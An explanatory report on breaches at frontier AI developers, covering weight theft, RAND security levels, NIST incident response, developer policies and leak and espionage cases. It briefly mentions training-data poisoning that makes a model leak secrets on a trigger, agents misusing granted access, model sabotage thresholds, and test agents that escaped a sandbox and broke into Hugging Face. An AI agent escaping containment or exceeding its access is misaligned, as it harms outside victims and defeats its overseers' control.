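# Security breaches at frontier AI developers: early protection, incident response and recovery

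## What a frontier developer protects, and what incident response is

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Like any large software company, it can suffer a security breach, in which a person or program gets into its systems, or information gets out of them, without permission. Incident response is the organised work of detecting a breach, limiting it, repairing the damage and learning from it.

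Much of the damage from a breach can be repaired. If a thief steals an employee's password, the company replaces it and the stolen one stops working. But the company cannot disable a stolen copy of the file that makes a trained model work. Such a theft is an irreversible loss, meaning harm that the developer cannot later undo.

### What can be lost

The most obvious target is the model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes a trained model work. Whoever holds a usable copy can run the model without the developer's restrictions and monitoring. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights avoids that expense but still needs the computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand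 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the file itself. Developers also keep checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training, and a late checkpoint may be worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model.

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to train or run a model better or more cheaply. Stealing them doesn't give the thief a working model, but it does provide a better way to build the next several. They can be very valuable. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. Their value also depends on whether the thief has the chips, data and engineers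 to use a training recipe, or a buyer who does. Algorithmic secrets are also much smaller than model weights, which run to terabytes. Some of the most important ideas in the field could leak through one overheard phone call.

The other assets need less explanation.

- A credential is a password, key or token that gives a person or program access to a system. A thief who has one gains whatever access its owner had, and often a route to more.
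- Customer data includes the documents and questions that clients send to a model. An attacker gains other people's private material, to sell or to use for extortion.
- The integrity of models and training systems means that nobody has tampered with them. An attacker who can alter training data, code or weights gains influence over how the model behaves for everyone who uses it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention one such case, in which an adversary poisons training data so that the finished model passes secrets out when something triggers it.
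- Control over the developer's own agents is the newest item. An agent is an AI model that runs with tools, so that it can execute code or open network connections, and works through long tasks with little supervision. An attacker who takes over an agent gains the access that the developer gave it. An agent can also misuse that access with no attacker involved.

### Four kinds of breach

The best-known kind of breach is an intrusion by an outsider. Operation Aurora, for example, which became public in 2010, began with deceptive messages to chosen employees and ended with the loss of trade secrets at Google and other American companies.

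In insider theft, an employee or contractor takes something they were allowed to see but not remove. The security specialists RAND interviewed for its 2024 report disagreed on many points but generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk.

A developer can leak its secrets by accident if someone misconfigures a server, leaves a spare copy of the weights in a less protected place, or says too much at a conference. Technical controls alone cannot stop employees from talking too freely, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat such slips as a major risk for algorithmic secrets.

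Last, a developer's own AI agents may act outside their intended environment. Developers usually run risky tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program from reaching anything outside it. Sandboxes can fail, as one did in July 2026 when OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In a breach of this kind, the developer is responsible for the intruder, and the victim may be someone else. Unlike a victim of foreign spies, the developer can switch the intruder off and may have records of what the intruder did.

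Measures against insiders also help against outsiders who pose as them, because an outsider with a stolen credential looks much like an employee at work. A serious loss does not require a sophisticated attack on the developer. By RAND's count, at least one and arguably two of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly by early 2024. RAND cited press reports about a language model from Meta and another from Mistral, a French developer.

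### The incident response cycle

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, publishes a widely used guide to incident response, SP 800-61, which is voluntary for private companies. The second revision, published in August 2012, described incident response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity, or review. The third phase combines three tasks that are worth distinguishing.

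Suppose a thief has stolen an engineer's access token at a frontier developer. Preparation is everything the company did before the theft to be ready for it, including deciding who has the authority to disconnect or shut down a system, writing procedures for the most likely emergencies, and making sure its systems keep logs.

Detection and analysis begin when a person or monitoring program detects the token in use at an unusual hour from an unusual place. NIST calls any observable occurrence on a computer system an event, so a login is an event. An incident is an occurrence that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems, or one that breaks or threatens to break the law or security rules. During analysis, the company works out whether the login is also an incident, since the engineer may just be travelling.

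If it is an incident, the next step is containment, which means stopping the breach from spreading or continuing. The company cuts the affected machines off from the network and rotates the credential (cancels it and issues a new one). Eradication means removing every foothold the intruder left behind, such as a second account they created or a small program that would let them back in. If the company skips this step, the same intruder may well return. Recovery means returning the systems to use in a state that can be trusted, sometimes by rebuilding them from clean copies. In the review, the company examines how the token got out and why nobody noticed sooner, and uses the answers to improve its preparation.

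Dwell time is the time between an intruder's entry and the moment they are shut out. It matters a great deal for theft because the intruder copies files during it. Fast detection can save a file that prevention failed to protect, if copying the file takes longer than detecting the intruder.

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the third revision of the guide, dropped the circle because incidents had changed. In 2012 they were relatively rare and narrow, and a separate team could usually deal with one in a day or two. Now they are frequent and do far more damage, and recovery often takes weeks or months. Waiting until recovery ends to draw lessons could mean a long delay, so the new guide recommends that organisations share many lessons as soon as they find them.

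The six functions of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework replace the four phases. Govern, Identify and Protect describe how a company manages security risk as a whole, including the readiness for incidents that the old preparation phase covered. Detect, Respond and Recover deal with the incident itself. Improvement, which used to be the last phase, now continues alongside all six functions.

In the third revision, Nelson and colleagues also add roles for company leadership, lawyers, press officers, human resources and outside contractors, though incident handlers remain central. They removed most of the practical instruction on how to handle an incident because, they say, the details change too often and differ too much between organisations for a fixed document to keep up. They replaced it with a long table of security outcomes, each given a high, medium or low priority for incident response,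 and some with recommendations. They tell organisations to use whichever model suits them best, so the older names, which follow the order of events, are still usable.

Neither version was written with stolen models in mind. NIST uses "recovery" to mean restoring the assets and operations that an incident affected. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original intact, so the developer has nothing to restore, even though it has lost exclusive control of the weights.

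### RAND's five security levels

That is one reason so much of the thinking about frontier developers has focused on preventing theft. The common vocabulary for this work comes from RAND's 2024 report, which drew on interviews with 32 experts from national security, the security industry and the AI companies. RAND first sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time, money and prior access behind a single operation. It then listed 38 ways an attacker might get at model weights and, with the experts' help, estimated how feasible each was for each class. It also defined a security level to match each class, from SL1 to SL5.

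| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources behind one operation | One measure it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor authentication: a login takes more than a password |
| SL2 | Professionals making an opportunistic attempt | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops |
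| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but real access | Staff work with the weights only through software that makes copying harder |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Hardware limits how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored |
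| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | 1,000 specialists with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | Weights sit on a completely isolated network, except those in production use |

The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL4 has also done everything in SL1 to SL3. In case one defence fails, RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. SL4 and SL5 differ partly in how frequent the operations in each class are. The top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 SL4-class operations a year, whereas only a handful of operations belong to the SL5 class.

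The SL4 measure in the table relies on model weights being very large. If the hardware lets data out only slowly, a thief needs a long time to remove a full copy, which gives defenders time to notice. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about this measure. Some thought it was extremely useful and caused little disruption to legitimate work, while others thought it was ineffective and very disruptive.

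They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but generally agreed less towards the top of the scale. On SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures would already stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The definitions reflect some of this doubt. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its class of attacker, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to" thwart most of them. RAND added that nobody could achieve SL5 at the time. The levels are therefore best read as a summary of informed opinion about what it would take to stop a given attacker. RAND did not offer them as a certificate or a legal standard, but people now use them to measure developers' security. According to Daily Sabah, the Financial Times reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3.

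Nobody has replaced the scale since 2024, though several groups have built on it. RAND itself extended it to algorithmic secrets in a study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, published on 20 July 2026. The study keeps the five classes of attacker and the definitions of the five levels. It renames SL3 for weights WSL3 (weight security level) and calls the equivalent for secrets ISL3 (insight security level). The measures differ because secrets are in code, documents, conversations and people's heads, so no one can lock them on a server. The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that few people hold all of it. A developer may aim for different levels on the two scales, for example WSL4 with ISL2. Most people still use the plain label "SL3" to refer to weights.

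*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns RAND's description of SL5, the top level, into a detailed standard. Its first version contains 43 controls and concentrates on buildings, hardware and staffing, which take years to plan. The target date is 2028 or 2029. NIST is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI systems, including model weights, in a separate project that does not revise RAND's scale.

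RAND's 2024 scale covers only the theft of model weights. It excludes tampering with models and planning how to limit the harm once a model has been stolen. From SL2 upwards, a developer has procedures and money for rapid incident response, but RAND's measures do not cover what responders should do about a copy that has already been stolen.

If some losses are irreversible, how early does a developer need strong security, and does every developer need the same level? After a breach, what can the developer still stop, repair or regain?

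## Three views on how to prepare for losses that cannot be undone

A developer can prepare for an irreversible loss in three main ways. It can build defences against the best state hackers before it has a model they would badly want. It can strengthen its security as its models become more dangerous, in step with other developers. Or it can accept that some models will get out whatever it does, and put more effort into responding quickly and helping society withstand the harm.

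### Early security: build it first and require it of everyone

The case for early security runs as follows:

1. Future AI models may matter to national security, so leading states will try to steal them.
2. Protecting an AI developer against such attackers is extremely hard and takes years.
3. If the work starts only when the danger is obvious, a dangerous model may exist before the work is finished.
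4. Nobody can reverse the theft of a model, and people outside the company bear much of the harm.
5. So developers should start now, aim to withstand states, and not be free to decide for themselves how much security is enough.

Jeffrey Ladish and Lennart Heim made most of this case in 2022 in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*. Ladish worked on Anthropic's security team and Heim worked on AI governance, though both wrote in a personal capacity. They expected states to target companies developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. They thought states would do this for military advantage, for valuable trade secrets, and out of fear that a rival state would build AGI first. A state that believes AGI is strategically important has a motive to steal it, even if the belief is wrong.

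They called for an "extraordinary" effort because attackers have so many ways into an AI company. The paper on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had 31 authors. Each developer has a laptop and needs some access to the models. The code usually runs on rented cloud servers, and the Linux kernel, one of many components, has over 20 million lines of code. Past failures also worried them. The Manhattan Project failed to keep its secrets despite the stakes. In 2020, attackers who were probably teenagers manipulated a few Twitter employees and took over the accounts of Elon Musk and Bill Gates. States can do far more, and some bought Pegasus, spyware that could take full control of an iPhone without its owner clicking on anything.

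Ladish and Heim wrote that security is "not a feature that's easy to tack on later". They also thought security would ease the race between developers, because careful companies would feel less pressure if reckless ones couldn't catch up by stealing.

RAND reached a similar conclusion about timing in 2024. It said that if AI improved rapidly over the next few years, adequate security would require investments "starting today", well beyond what developers seemed likely to make. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, RAND researcher Sella Nevo said that coming models worried him more than existing ones. He called it "eminently plausible" that models would have significant national security importance within two years. That forecast looks about right. According to a Financial Times report relayed by The Free Press Journal (2026), US officials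 had revealed by December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both developed software that could break certain encryption standards, which protect financial systems and sensitive government information.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give similar advice on algorithmic secrets: an organisation that may eventually need the highest levels of protection should plan now for whatever takes longest, such as buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks.

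A separate question is whether early protection should be compulsory. RAND pointed out that one security team's judgment can affect many people outside its company, so policymakers need to be able to engage with developers on how they manage risk. It left open whether they should do so through regulation or voluntary commitments. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser and one of the experts RAND thanked, went further. In the Financial Times report, she said that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official quoted alongside her, said that doing more would involve isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and restricting what employees can see. Rosen accepted that these measures could slow development. She also wanted the government to give developers classified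 threat assessments and specialist help.

None of them quite argues for the same high level of security at every developer. RAND expected that security might depend on each model's assessed risk, with strong measures as a possible default for potentially risky models that nobody had assessed yet. It also left out models whose developers publish the weights, since there is no point in guarding weights that are public.

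It isn't clear that a company can withstand an attack by a leading state. A commenter on Ladish and Heim's essay, who had worked at two of the largest technology companies, thought it was probably impossible without a state's help. The commenter wrote that truly secure infrastructure would mean designing the hardware and software in-house and requiring several people to approve every change. In a later talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish said he thought the problem could be solved but would take work.

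### Stepwise security: raise it with capability, and together

Very strong security costs money and slows research, so a developer may prefer to wait until a model's abilities call for it. Anthropic made this its formal policy in September 2023 with the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The RSP relied on if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months (Anthropic, 2026).

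At first, Anthropic bound itself whatever its competitors did. In version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it still described the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. It gave up that unconditional commitment in version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. Its argument is about collective action:

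1. What matters to society is the total risk from all AI developers.
2. If one developer pauses to install safeguards while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace.
3. The developer that paused loses its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.
4. One company may be unable to achieve the strongest safeguards alone.
5. So a developer should promise only what it can do alone, and press for the rest across the whole industry.

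Anthropic says that the situation in the second premise has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. It supports the fourth premise by citing RAND's judgment that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from the national security community.

Anthropic said it also made the change because governments had acted slowly on AI safety and because it was harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't establish that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

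This is awkward for anyone who wants security to follow measured capability, because the measurement is supposed to trigger the security. Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards in unclear cases, which is sensible but brings the policy closer to early security.

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The measures most relevant to security are these:

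| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft, such as central control of outside applications and software updates |
| Significantly help expert teams make new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Security roughly at SL4, depending on the likely attackers |
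| Sabotage an organisation that relies on it heavily and gives it extensive access | Report on the model's abilities and tendencies, and on how Anthropic monitors it | Limits on internal access, code review and monitoring of AI systems |
| Automate or greatly accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams | Research into unusual defences against the best-resourced attackers; central records of all critical development work, with AI searching them for threats | Security roughly at SL4, and controls that even the chief executive cannot get around |

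Anthropic does not promise to reach SL4 unilaterally at any of these thresholds. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, notes that SL4 has become an industry-wide recommendation and that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. It adds that Anthropic is not lowering any of its existing protections.

Some commitments about "highly capable" models depend on competitors. Version 3.0 defines these as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that nobody else soon will, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or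 exceed their protections, and will delay development until it can do so. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match the safeguard but will not necessarily delay development.

Under these terms, Anthropic has no duty to delay if it is in a close race with even one careless competitor. It also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies.

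The July 2026 revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4) keeps the collective-action argument and the SL4 recommendations but changes the test for automated research. A model now meets that test if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation.

Anthropic puts its more detailed plans in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. In the October 2026 edition, Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. In May, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototype isolated environments, mainly to find out how much they would reduce productivity, and planned to run some models in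 isolation soon. It also thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to meet most of its goals by then, but the deadline for its main security goal is months later.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models remain. Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety but decides for itself what counts as one. Outside review partly answers this objection, since version 3.0 requires at least one independent reviewer whenever a risk report covers highly capable models and its public version omits important information. But the reviewer can only criticise, and Anthropic's leaders still decide.

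The collective-action argument is strongest against a developer pausing on its own. It is a much weaker reason to delay security measures that barely slow research, and Anthropic says it introduced its ASL-3 protections unilaterally at reasonable cost. Among security measures, the argument matters most for those that get in the way of daily work, like the ones Rosen listed, because competition makes them hard to accept. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to The Indian Express. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states.

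A developer can also fall behind if a rival steals its best model. The time the developer saved by skipping security may then have helped the rival more. Ladish and Heim's point about easing the race is therefore a reply to Anthropic's second and third premises, at least where the likely thief is a competitor or a state that backs one.

### Resilience: expect breaches and prepare to absorb them

In *Built for broad benefit* (June 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a "resilience ecosystem", meaning the organisations, systems and people that would let society anticipate, withstand, adapt to and quickly recover from disruption by AI. They compare AI to cars, which became broadly beneficial because societies added seatbelts, traffic laws, driving licences and crash tests. They think concentrated power makes societies fragile, so they want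 many people to have access to powerful AI and to help build the protections.

In *Resilience in the age of AI*, the OpenAI Foundation prefers the example of electricity. After Thomas Edison's power station lit part of Manhattan in 1882, electricity caused fires and electrocutions, and some cities debated abandoning it. Instead, people added insulated wires, circuit breakers, independent testing and a national code.

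Altman and Pachocki do not discuss stolen models. Applied to theft, though, their reasoning gives a serious argument:

1. Dangerous capabilities will probably spread, whether through theft, accidental leaks, open publication or another developer's own work.
2. No single developer can prevent this.
3. A stolen model does its harm through later acts, such as a cyberattack, and other people can still block those acts or limit the damage.
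4. Defenders with good AI can do this much faster.
5. So a large share of the effort should go into response, defenders and society's ability to recover.

Altman had made the second point in April. According to a summary of his *Our principles* (2026) by the news site ForkLog, he wrote that no single lab could secure a good future on its own.

The best evidence for the fourth premise comes from a victim, Hugging Face. After the July 2026 intrusion, its staff first tried using leading models, through commercial services, to work out what the attacker had done. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and the filters could not tell a defender from an attacker. The staff then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which means that its developer has published the weights and anyone can run it. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*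 (2026), this let the company analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. Running the model on its own machines also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in-house.

Hugging Face recommends that defenders choose and check such a model before they need it. It adds that this is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models, nor is it an argument for leaving weights unguarded. Defenders need a capable model that won't refuse the work. An open-weight model met that need here, and a commercial provider could meet much of it by loosening restrictions for verified defenders.

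The comparisons with cars and electricity are limited because people made both safer over decades by learning from many separate accidents, each small enough for society to survive. A pandemic that someone started with help from a stolen model would not allow that kind of learning. The OpenAI Foundation partly accepts this point. It says that electricity took decades to make safe while AI is changing within years, so people must build protections alongside the technology. It expects to invest more than $1 billion across several programmes over the following year.

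Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) lists disease surveillance, stockpiles, hardened infrastructure and response capacity as investments that take years and that nobody can improvise in a crisis. Like security, resilience works best if someone starts building it before the need is obvious.

Another worry is that a developer could use talk of resilience to shift its own burdens onto everyone else. California has sued OpenAI over its conduct before the Hugging Face attack. The state's attorney general alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. OpenAI describes the attack as a warning shot for the world, but its own response included preventive measures such as tighter controls on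 agents and better-isolated tests. Altman and Pachocki also say that powerful systems must remain under human control. The serious version of the resilience view concerns how to divide effort between prevention and recovery, and it does not excuse careless developers.

### What supporters of all three accept

Most of the people and companies named here fit more than one view, and Anthropic fits all three. Its proposals for US law would require a security programme from every developer that trains models using more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. This requirement is close to the compulsory part of early security. Each programme would also be "scaled to the consequences of compromise", as in stepwise security. The second half of the proposals is about resilience.

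Altman and Pachocki also want an international organisation that could coordinate leading AI projects and slow them down when necessary. This closely resembles Anthropic's case for acting together.

There is wide agreement that current defences would not stop a determined state. According to The Free Press Journal, Anthropic acknowledged this about its own security in an August 2026 risk report and said that no leading developer had reached the necessary level. RAND, Anthropic and Rosen all think the strongest protection will need government help, and nobody argues for waiting until a disaster to start preparing.

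A developer could therefore do some of everything, but it has limited engineering time. The Indian Express reports, citing one unnamed source, that OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026. In May, Anthropic postponed its work on isolated environments by more than four months to put the same resources into general hardening. The three views differ on how to make such choices.

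### Where they part

The three views differ first over which losses cannot be undone. Everyone accepts that a developer cannot recall a stolen copy. Supporters of early security tend to treat the resulting harm as permanent too. For Anthropic, the seriousness of a theft depends on what the stolen model can do, so the theft of a weaker model may be tolerable. Supporters of resilience hope that the harm will shrink as defenders adapt. If a stolen model were dangerous for only a few months, a society that could protect itself during those months would avoid most of the damage.

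Stepwise security also depends on being able to add strong protection quickly. A developer that waits for a threshold must have the next set of safeguards working by the time a model reaches it. Anthropic did this with ASL-3 in May 2025, but defences against states take much more work. If Ladish and Heim are right that security is hard to add later, the stepwise approach could fail when strong protection is most needed.

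Supporters of early security and supporters of stepwise security both fear that one developer with weak security could undo the others' work, but they draw opposite conclusions. Neuberger would require more of the labs. Anthropic also supports legal requirements, but it will not commit to the highest standards alone until those requirements exist. If one weak developer matters less than both groups fear, Anthropic has less reason to hold back and governments have less reason to insist on the same rules for everyone. Supporters of resilience assume that some developer will always have weak security.

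The last dispute is over how much a good response can save. Supporters of early security expect that a developer can do little once a full copy of the weights has left its systems. Supporters of resilience expect more from fast defenders, and can point to the speed of the investigation at Hugging Face. But the intruder there got into internal datasets and took credentials, which the company could cancel.

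## Which losses are final, and how long they matter

Hugging Face could cancel its stolen credentials because a credential works only while the company's computers accept it. A stolen model runs on the thief's computers, without the developer's systems. A developer can usually undo a theft if what was stolen still depends on systems the developer controls, which explains most of the difference between repairable and final losses.

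### What a developer can still do

Credentials are the easiest case because rotation makes a stolen copy useless. But the developer has to find and rotate every credential the thief might have copied, and rotation doesn't undo what the thief did beforehand. Similarly, revoking a dismissed employee's access stops them from opening more files, but they still remember the ones they read.

Tampering is often repairable too, because the developer can return to a checkpoint it saved before the attack. The hard part is knowing when the attack began. If nobody can tell, the developer may have to train the model again, at full cost, on data it trusts. The developer also can't take back the answers the altered model has already given to customers.

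A developer can stop its own agents by shutting down the computers they run on and cancelling their credentials, but only while the agents run on computers the developer controls. If an agent copied model weights to an outside machine, shutting down the original would no longer be enough.

After a theft of customer data, the developer can warn its customers, who can change any passwords in the stolen documents and watch for fraud. But the developer can't retrieve a stolen medical record or business plan. Criminals who take a ransom sometimes promise to delete the files, but the developer has no way to check that they did.

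Stolen weights and secrets leave the developer with the fewest options. It can help the police, ask websites to remove copies of a model, and warn the people a thief is most likely to attack. A court can punish someone who steals a secret or forbid a company from using it, but a rival's engineers who have learned the secret will still know it.

| What is lost | What the developer can still do | What it cannot undo |
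|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Cancel them and issue new ones | Anything the thief did or copied before then |
| An insider's access | Close accounts, collect devices, dismiss the person | What the person remembers or has passed on |
| Integrity of a model | Return to a clean checkpoint, or retrain | Harm to people who relied on the altered model |
| Control over agents | Shut them down and cancel their credentials | What they did to other people's systems |
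| Customer data | Warn customers, who can change passwords and watch for fraud | The thief's knowledge of the contents |
| Model weights and checkpoints | Ask hosts to remove public copies, warn likely victims | The existence of working copies elsewhere |
| Algorithmic secrets | Sue, help prosecutors, develop better methods | The thief's knowledge of the method |

Every row has an entry in the last column, so "reversible" is a matter of degree. The theft of credentials is reversible in that the developer can stop further harm, whereas a thief who has taken weights or secrets can keep causing new harm after the developer has shut them out.

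### Models that have already escaped

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. About a week later, someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. CyberScoop reported that the link spread quickly and the model was soon easy to get by torrent, a form of file sharing in which people download pieces of a file from one another instead of a central server. One person proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's own page on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

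Meta responded with takedown requests. In one, which Vice quoted, Meta called a posted copy an "unauthorized distribution of Meta Properties" and a copyright infringement. In a notice to GitHub dated 20 March, Meta (2023) complained about a repository, or project folder, that other users had copied. Meta alleged that all or most of the copies infringed its rights equally, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

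The requests therefore removed many of the most convenient sources. They may also have discouraged established companies from openly building products on the leaked copy. But no company ran the torrents, so Meta had nobody to send a notice to. People who had already downloaded the weights kept them. Copyright law does little against a criminal and even less against a foreign intelligence service, which would have no reason to post its copy where Meta could find it.

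The Mistral leak took place outside the developer's systems. In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a language model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed on X that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. He described it as a compressed, watermarked copy of an old model. Mensch left a comment on the download page suggesting that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral, but didn't demand the model's removal. A developer can cut off a careless customer, but the customer's copy may already have spread by then.

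A loss can become final within a few hours. In April 2024, researchers at Microsoft published a model called WizardLM 2, then deleted it the same day because they had missed a required test for toxic output. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had already downloaded it and uploaded it elsewhere. This was a mistaken release, not a break-in, but Microsoft had the same problem as Meta.

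These cases are good evidence about copying but weak evidence about harm. Governments did not regard any of the three models as dangerous in the way they regard the best models of 2026, and Meta and Mistral both later published the weights of other models for anyone to use.

### Secrets that leave with people

The best documented theft of AI secrets is the case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. He took information about the machines that train models, rather than a model itself. The information covered Google's specialised AI chips, the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer, and a custom networking component. Prosecutors said he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded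 the material to his own computer.

By then Ding had founded a company in China that proposed to build systems for training large AI models. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, he circulated a company document that mentioned experience with Google's platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors also said that while he was in China promoting the company, an intern used his Google badge to make him appear to be at the office.

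A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* described the thefts as being for the benefit of the People's Republic of China. In August the judge threw out all seven espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stand, though Ding is appealing.

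On 1 September, the judge sentenced former Google engineer Ding to 12 months in prison minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release. The standard range was zero to six months, but the judge thought that was too low for a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". The State Department has since imposed sanctions on Ding's business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

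Prison and sanctions may deter other employees, and sanctions make it harder for a company to profit from what it has received. But they came late. Police arrested Ding 22 months after the uploads began, and a judge sentenced him more than four years after they began. Prosecutors argued that the technology could have given him and his companies an unfair advantage, but nobody has publicly measured what Google lost.

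Speech is even harder to trace than files. In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with using a hidden device to intercept conversations. He has pleaded not guilty. According to KSAT's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), OpenAI found an audio recorder on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference room television. The company then installed a camera in the room, which the FBI says filmed the engineer checking behind the television. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

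Prosecutors have since told the court that investigators recovered 540 recordings from one of his devices, dozens of which allegedly captured meetings at OpenAI, and that he had trade-secret material on his computer. But a week earlier they had said they knew of no evidence that he had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. The judge released him on a $1 million bond and said there was "no spy story", according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. The Indian Express reports that a court filing describes regular contact between the engineer and a Saudi royal who tried to recruit him for a new AI company. The engineer's lawyer expects most or all of the government's concerns to prove unfounded. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

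Whatever the verdict, the case illustrates how little a developer can do about a spoken secret. OpenAI removed the recorder quickly, about two days after someone installed it. But if the prosecutors are right about the 540 recordings, the listening may have begun before then. And if anyone has passed a recording on, OpenAI can't invalidate the information in it the way it could cancel a stolen access key.

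Sometimes a developer can't tell how important the lost information was. In 2023 an outsider broke into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only chat channels open to the whole company. In October 2026, a startup called Cathedral Systems said it had got into Anthropic channels where employees discussed sensitive model details. In describing the data, Anthropic mentioned business contacts and basic user records. A company can count the records in a stolen database much more easily than it can judge what a skilled rival could learn from a year of engineers' conversations.

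### Discoveries that a thief could use against everyone

Frontier developers now also hold secrets unrelated to training models. In December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that leading AI companies had found weaknesses in some encryption now in use, which they had reported privately to the government. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that these discoveries are separate from a highly theoretical finding Anthropic published the same week, and that a US official declined to name the companies.

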